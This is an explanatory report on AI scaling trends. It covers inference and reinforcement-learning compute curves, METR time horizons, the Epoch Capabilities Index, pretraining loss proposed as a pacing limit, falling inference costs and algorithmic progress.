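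*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula can cover every task. Its alternative is a neural network trained to extrapolate from a model's earlier scores and the model's losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error in predicting accuracy was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for sigmoid fits. The sigmoid's error is still small enough for many purposes, but an average is little guide to how well the fit predicts an individual task whose score is about to jump.

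### More compute for each answer

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, one plotted against training compute and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, the points rose in roughly a straight line. The horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers on them.

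Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that many people misread charts of AI accuracy against compute. A straight line on the usual chart of Moore's law means exponential progress because the vertical axis is logarithmic, but on these charts the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each further point of accuracy multiplies the compute required. Ord called this the typical sign of brute force, though he guessed that o1 was doing better than that.

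He made a similar objection to the results of OpenAI's next model, o3, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. The most expensive version of o3 scored 88%, far above o1, but used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. The chart had no o1 and o3 results at the same level of compute, so it could not show how much better o3 was at a given cost.

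Ord suggested looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead. If the curve moves to the left, each score takes less compute by a constant factor. A curve that becomes steeper or levels off at a higher score is a larger advance. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice, was an advance of this larger kind for chess programs. It halves the exponent in the amount of compute a search needs, so the same tenfold increase in compute adds twice as much depth.

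Brute force has a scaling curve of its own. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Coverage itself did not follow a power law in the number of attempts k, but its logarithm approximately did:

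−ln(coverage) = a·k^(−b).

A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench figures has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It gives coverage of 16%, 32%, 50%, 65% and 76% at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The first three tenfold increases each add 15 to 18 points, so a power law again looks like a logarithm in the middle of the range.

The power law is surprising at first, because on any single problem the chance of failure falls exponentially. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, the chance that it fails k times in a row is 0.9^k, which is only 0.5% after 50 attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the mixture of easy and hard problems produces the slower overall curve. Suppose that the success rates p on different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share still unsolved after k attempts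 is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp from 0 to 1 = 1/(k + 1),

which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. The attempts quickly solve the easy problems and leave the very hard ones. If the number of problems with success rates near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small, the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues found such a tail of very hard problems in data from models solving 128 mathematics problems. Their account also predicts when the power law will fail, since a benchmark without that tail should improve faster.

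Coverage helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right. A program can test code or check a formal proof, but most questions have no such check. On a set of mathematics word problems, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4% by increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. When they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the same increase raised the score at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

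Longer reasoning also stops helping at some point. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute per question and then flattened, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems and found that accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then fell. Both models were small for 2026, so the strongest systems may peak at a different length.

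### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's other o1 chart concerned reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the results depend on compute. They fitted the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, R, with

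R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is compute, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, B sets the steepness of the curve, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. Like the bounded formula for loss, this formula is a sigmoid in the logarithm of C that becomes a power law at high compute.

In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 100,000. The new results followed the prediction closely. The sigmoid's predicted ceiling was 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same data, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left the early part of the run out of the fit, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, but the sigmoid's did not change.

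The prediction succeeded, but it covered only a doubling of compute. The curve is also steep, which leaves little room for a stretch where performance rises with the logarithm of compute. In one comparison, B was about 2, so a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain while compute rises only fourfold.

However, developers can raise the ceiling. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models and longer reasoning also raised it. If each new model has a higher ceiling, performance could keep improving steadily from one model to the next, even though each training run levels off.

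A logarithmic curve can fit the early part of such a run about as well as a sigmoid. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and found that they fitted almost equally well. They then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The data up to step 200 could not reliably predict which curve each run would follow.

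Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which used small models trained on chess. Most of their runs ended before performance levelled off, so they could not estimate a ceiling and fitted a logarithm instead. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed amount to the share of puzzles solved, and that amount was larger for models with more pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. This complicates Altman's formula, because the gain from reinforcement learning depends on how much pretraining the model has had, so the same total compute can give different results.

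Outside language models, performance has risen with the logarithm of compute over a wider range. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the average score per episode of training changed too unevenly to extrapolate. The same systems' Elo ratings, however, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the line reliably predicted ratings at up to 100 times more compute. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so they need not level off as a percentage of problems solved must when it nears 100%.

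## Capability of released models over time

Charts of AI progress usually plot capability against a model's release date rather than its compute, so they combine the effects of larger training runs, better methods and new kinds of training, in proportions that companies rarely disclose. The main measures of capability are the length of task a model can complete, a score that pools many benchmarks, and pretraining loss. These measures give different dates for when progress sped up.

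### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR collected software and research tasks, paid people with relevant expertise to do them, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the tasks to models released from 2019 on and fitted a curve to each model's results:

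p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. With h = 1 hour and β = 0.86, a model completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. The formula does not include the model's own running time.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings in six years. METR's fit gave a doubling time of seven months, which means horizons grew 3.3-fold a year.

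By November 2026 the estimated doubling time had shortened to 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best public models reached about 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The rise from about one hour in March 2025 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This two-point estimate is rougher than METR's because the tasks changed in between, but it also shows much faster growth than the original trend.

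Estimates for individual models became less precise as horizons grew. METR's February progress report (2026) explains that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, as about 12. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans about two years of progress at a doubling time of seven months. METR had also guessed, rather than measured, how long people would need for many of the longest tasks.

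The trend mainly describes tasks with answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

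Time horizons on everyday work may be far shorter than METR's trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used ECI scores to extrapolate that trend to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR measured 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is shorter. If β were 0.86, 27 hours at 50% would correspond to about 5.4 hours at 80%, which is still 27 times OpenAI's figure. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October 2026. However, four months is a short record.

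### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because new models get almost everything right on old tests and old models get almost everything wrong on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It estimates every model's ability θ and every benchmark's difficulty b together, so that the predicted score is

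S = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is the benchmark's steepness. Two models that share no benchmark can still receive comparable scores if other models took both sets of tests.

With a = 0.2, for example, five extra points of ability raise a score from 27% to 50%, the next five to 73%, and another five to 88%. Each step adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(S/(1 − S)).

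The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, but this does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The scores would fit the data equally well with 100 added to each, and the percentage would then be different, so only differences in points are meaningful.

Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose linearly by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, such as o1, appeared in September 2024. Other models improved by 6 points a year.

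### The same progress on three scales

The claim that ECI rises linearly over time is separate from the claim that the logarithm of the time horizon does. Suppose that a model has a constant risk of failure in each hour of work, so its chance of completing a t-hour task is 2^(−t/h), and that its time horizon h doubles every six months.

| Months | Horizon | Share of one-hour tasks completed | Logarithm of the odds |
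|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% | 0.00 |
| 6 | 2 hours | 71% | 0.88 |
| 12 | 4 hours | 84% | 1.67 |
| 18 | 8 hours | 92% | 2.40 |
| 24 | 16 hours | 96% | 3.12 |

The horizon grows exponentially, while the share of one-hour tasks completed levels off. The last column, the closest to an ability score, rises almost linearly, but by slightly less at each step. If it rose exactly linearly, the horizon's doubling time would shorten. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the scale used.

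### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies if y is the logarithm of the time horizon |
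|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A constant doubling time for each group |
| Line with up to one break | Straight before and after the break | Doubling time changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Doubling time shortens slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
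| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Horizon follows a double exponential |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Horizon becomes infinite at a finite date |

Here t is the number of years since the first observation. All the curves have an adjustable constant a, so the arbitrary zero of an ability scale doesn't affect the comparison. The power law here relates ability to time, whereas neural scaling laws relate loss to compute, parameters or data.

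Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data and measured its errors on later data. It then added the next observation to the early data, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the record ended. The main score was the root-mean-square error on all observations in the six months after the fitted data ended. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon in advance to balance a demanding forecast against the short history available.

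The choice of models can also affect the result, because if companies release models more often, a chart with one point per release gives recent months more weight. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that beat all earlier ones, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the record of best scores into daily values, one by holding each best score until the next and the other by drawing a line between them. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

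| Measure | First cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | No acceleration; a single line predicted best |

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models' scores started higher and rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Epoch AI tested this result by removing single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checking whether another curve then predicted better. On individual measures, several curves that bend upwards came close enough that Epoch AI could not rule them out.

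Six months is too short to distinguish steady growth in ECI from accelerating growth. Suppose one forecast has ECI rising by 14 points a year, while another starts at that rate but has the annual rate increase by 3 points each year. After six months the forecasts differ by less than 0.4 points, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, o1-mini, is 5 points wide. After five years the forecasts differ by 37.5 points. The curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted to computing records were also hard to tell apart over short periods.

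The winning curve depends on hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before September 2024. Its success therefore does not show that a forecaster in early 2024 could have predicted the acceleration. A similar change in method could make the new line inaccurate too.

The three measures that accelerated all cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, so they are not independent confirmations. Companies have used reinforcement learning heavily in those fields, where a program can check the answers. WeirdML V2 also tests programming, but it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change in that test.

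### One frontier, several companies

The date of the acceleration depends on the measure. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that time-horizon growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. April was five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, so reasoning models cannot fully explain the faster ECI growth unless the estimated date is several months too early, which is possible with so few leading models.

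A trend line through the best models also combines the products of different companies. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than the overall frontier speeding up twice.

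The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic's models improved faster because AI was helping to build them, better models could speed up development again. If Anthropic was adopting a method that OpenAI already used, there is less reason to expect another acceleration.

The record of Anthropic's models is too short to show whether their scores began rising faster or jumped once. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's own version of the index, which the company calculates from public and internal benchmarks. Scores on it rose about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, from a larger family of models, then scored 5.8 points above that trend line. In November 2026, METR published a chart that included unreleased Anthropic models and showed a later trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different lines in *dprkay's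 Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted quite well. Extending that line predicts much slower growth than extending METR's.

### The case for a sigmoid

Epoch AI's smooth curves are all either straight or bend upwards, so only the line with a break could have shown a slowdown. In February 2026, Ge and co-authors instead fitted a sigmoid to the time-horizon record and put its midpoint in June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over.

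Later models are strong evidence against that fit if the sigmoid describes the horizon in hours. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of nearly two hours, so a curve that passed near the leading models at its midpoint in June 2025 would level off at roughly four hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, though the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is not far above that ceiling. The 27 hours METR reported in November 2026 is almost seven times the ceiling.

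A sigmoid in the logarithm of the horizon is harder to reject. It would require the doubling time to lengthen after June 2025, but METR's estimates of it shortened. However, a logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so a gradual one could look like an exponential for a year or two. The data rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but not a sigmoid whose midpoint is still ahead.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

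Unlike a benchmark score, pretraining loss has no ceiling, and unlike an ability score, it has no arbitrary zero. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. All the models were tested on the same text, which OpenAI took from its own code and kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss to agree on limits to how quickly they advance.

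Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the chart's "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of 2.46.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the models of 2026 brought it below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the losses of released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With other ways of fitting the trend, the later fall is between four and ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

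This is the reverse of what a neural scaling law predicts when compute grows at a steady rate. The part of the loss above the floor should shrink by a constant percentage each year, so the loss should fall by less each year. Effective compute, which is actual compute adjusted for better methods, must have grown much faster in 2026 than before.

By a rough calculation, effective compute grew only about 1.5-fold a year before the break and about 19-fold a year just after it. The calculation assumes that 0.3 of the loss was removable when the trend changed and that the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applies to OpenAI's code. The slow period is as surprising as the fast one, because developers in general were increasing training compute about fourfold a year, not counting gains from better methods.

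Under the same assumptions, effective compute grew about 2.7-fold a year on average over the whole four years. If only 0.2 of the loss was removable, it grew about fivefold a year. The 2026 models could therefore have been catching up with an ordinary trend after a long delay, but the calculation can't establish this because nobody knows the loss floor for this text. Pachocki lists this among the difficulties of using loss as a limit.

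### Why the loss fell faster

Delayed improvements are a plausible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results all at once. During those two years, OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power in quick succession. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months, which is enough time for a large training run, since outside estimates are that one takes three to four months.

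Part of the bend in a chart of loss against date comes from OpenAI's decisions about which sizes of model to train and release. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. So OpenAI could already reach a lower loss in 2025 with a bigger model, but its next releases did not match GPT-4.5.

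Faster research is the most consequential explanation, especially if AI did some of the work. A heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. However, OpenAI's break came in February, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, as early as 2027, which would put the main effect after the break. Faster research and delayed improvements could also both have contributed, and a chart with only dates on its horizontal axis cannot separate them. Raschka said he would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on that axis.

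The measurement may also have changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer to split text into tokens, but OpenAI switched to another for GPT-4o. Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 on a passage of 1,000 tokens. A new tokenizer that splits the passage into 900 tokens would raise the average loss per token from 0.90 to 1.00, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would make progress before 2026 look too slow and exaggerate the sevenfold ratio, but it would not explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

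Toby Ord has raised two further doubts, that the shape of the curve could be an artefact and that newer models may simply have trained on more code. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, provide some evidence against the concern about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured 19 of them on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and found that their losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated. However, OpenAI's training mixture may have changed more than those of the open-weight models.

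### Anthropic's curve and what loss leaves out

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented it as a response to Pachocki's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws. According to Techkoll's report on METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

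The contrast gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, because a general acceleration of research should have produced a clear break at both companies, not mainly at OpenAI. However, the two companies measured loss on different text, so the sizes of their yearly declines are not comparable.

Kaplan objects to loss as a measure of ability mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He reports that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on ECI with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss alone would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

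OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The 22-point gain equals about 19 months of progress at the frontier at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o.

Ivanov estimated how much open-weight reasoning models improved for reasons other than lower loss. A linear formula using the base model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores among the 19 models. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement came from something other than lower loss. The data cover only 18 months, and the share may differ for leading closed models.

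Developers could also manipulate loss if it were subject to a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice this, but less obvious manipulation would be harder to identify because a legitimate change of tokenizer or training objective could also raise the measured loss.

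METR researchers found no break in ECI or in METR's own capability index at the time of the acceleration in loss, Techkoll reports. ECI had started rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In a note of 5 December, the researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Improvements in this skill could have raised benchmark scores in 2024 and 2025 while loss hardly changed, and OpenAI's later progress could have depended more on pretraining. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing the scores of successive models at the same number of output tokens.

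## The falling cost of a given level of AI performance

Ability scores and time horizons track the best models at each date, but many buyers care more about the current cost of performance that was new a year ago. To measure this, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a curve to the prices. Companies charge for language models by the token, so an answer costs the price per token times the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

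### Prices for a fixed score

In 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks, using prices from November 2021 to February 2025. For each score that was once a record, it selected the models that achieved at least that score at a lower price than any earlier model had, and fitted an exponential to their prices per token. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, for example, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of about tenfold a year.

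The steepest rates come from very short records, since Epoch AI required only four prices for a fit. The lowest price of a model that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to 12 cents that December. This 63-fold fall in seven months is equivalent to more than 1,000-fold a year, but the record is shorter than a year. An exponential fitted the prices much better than a straight line, but that is an easy test to pass because a falling straight line soon predicts negative prices.

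The study left out reasoning models, which use so many tokens that their price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the study less than ideal evidence, both because of this omission and because developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks. It estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, or fivefold at an annual rate.

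Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025, took the lowest price on offer for each model, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on the test. They then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·ln(S/(1 − S)) + β₂·t,

where S is the score and t is time in years. The second term allows for better models costing more, so e^(−β₂) is the yearly fall in price at a constant score. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

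| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all such models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME, mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too few models |

The software estimate comes from 13 prices and is compatible with no fall at all.

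### Removing competition and hardware

Prices can fall because sellers accept thinner margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the last column as the fall in price excluding changes in margins. The difference is small on science questions (5.3 against 4.6), but in mathematics the two figures differ by a factor of 2.5.

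They next removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They assumed that the cost of computation falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much each year. That leaves a fall of 4.60/1.43 = 3.2-fold a year for science and 3.3-fold for mathematics. The result hardly depends on the hardware figure. The title of the source they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.30, which would leave 3.5-fold for science. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025 would leave 3.1-fold.

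Gundlach and colleagues call the remaining threefold fall algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data, small models trained to imitate large ones, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. It would also include any tuning to the benchmarks.

The choice of models affects the estimate much more than the hardware adjustment does. When they included every open-weight model instead of only the leading ones, the price decline on science questions shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes the possibility that prices rose. They argue that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the threefold figure describes what a careful buyer could get, not the typical model.

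### A fall that slows with age

Epoch AI published a larger estimate in September 2026. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell faster in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and slower in games, by 7- to 10-fold. A model from OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report, dates the measured trend from 2023.

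A single exponential fits the average decline in cost well, but not the decline for any one score. The cost of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. At the initial rate, the cost would fall about 5,600-fold over those two years. If the rate slows evenly between the two figures, the cost falls about 350-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, before competitors and better methods bring the price down.

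*The Price of Progress* shows a similar pattern. The price of achieving the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's 2025 study fits this pattern less well. Excluding prices from before 2024 raised the median rate of decline from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and the rate generally rose even for scores that models had first reached before then. If the time since models first reached a score were the only influence, those declines should have slowed. Prices may have fallen unusually fast across the whole market in 2024, or the shorter records may have exaggerated the trend.

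A price index for the whole market falls far more slowly than the price of the cheapest option. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark results and found that the price per token at constant ability roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026, a yearly fall of 0.73 in natural logarithms. Prices fell only about 10% a year by the method that statistical agencies use for software, which follows the price of each model separately and so misses the gain when a better model replaces it. Leaving out benchmarks that developers may have trained on barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the yearly fall of 0.73 by 0.49, or about two-thirds.

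These are all prices, which can fall below cost. If AI companies sell at a loss to win customers, their investors are funding part of the price decline.

### Inferring compute savings from a scaling law

Training also takes less computation than it used to. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation a network needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 15 or 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the requirement for language models halved every eight months, falling about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

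Nobody trained the same language model every year, so such estimates depend on a scaling law. Suppose the loss above the floor is K·C^(−γ), where C is training compute, and a new method lowers K from K₁ to K₂. The new method then reaches the same loss with (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ) times less compute. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, a method that removes 12% of the loss above the floor lowers the loss as much as doubling the compute would. This factor is the same at every scale, because the two methods' curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes.

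If the new method also changes the exponent, from γ₁ to a larger γ₂, the lines spread apart and the saving becomes

(K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₂)·C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂).

The saving is now a power law in compute. By Sahal's identity, it grows exponentially with time whenever developers increase compute exponentially, even if nobody invents anything new.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the lines are parallel. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. A modern transformer and one without the improvements made since 2017 had nearly parallel lines, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor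 throughout.

They also found that the savings from separate changes do not simply multiply. The savings from each change between an LSTM and a modern transformer, measured one at a time, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical scale of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
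|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's recipe | 352 |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Together | About 3,360 |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is about a seventh of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate, but the yearly rates over eleven years are much closer, at 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold respectively. The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from very small models, and it depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale.

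A single yearly rate is hard to interpret if savings depend on scale. If each year's modern mixture-of-experts transformer uses 4.1 times as much compute as the last, its advantage over an LSTM grows about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

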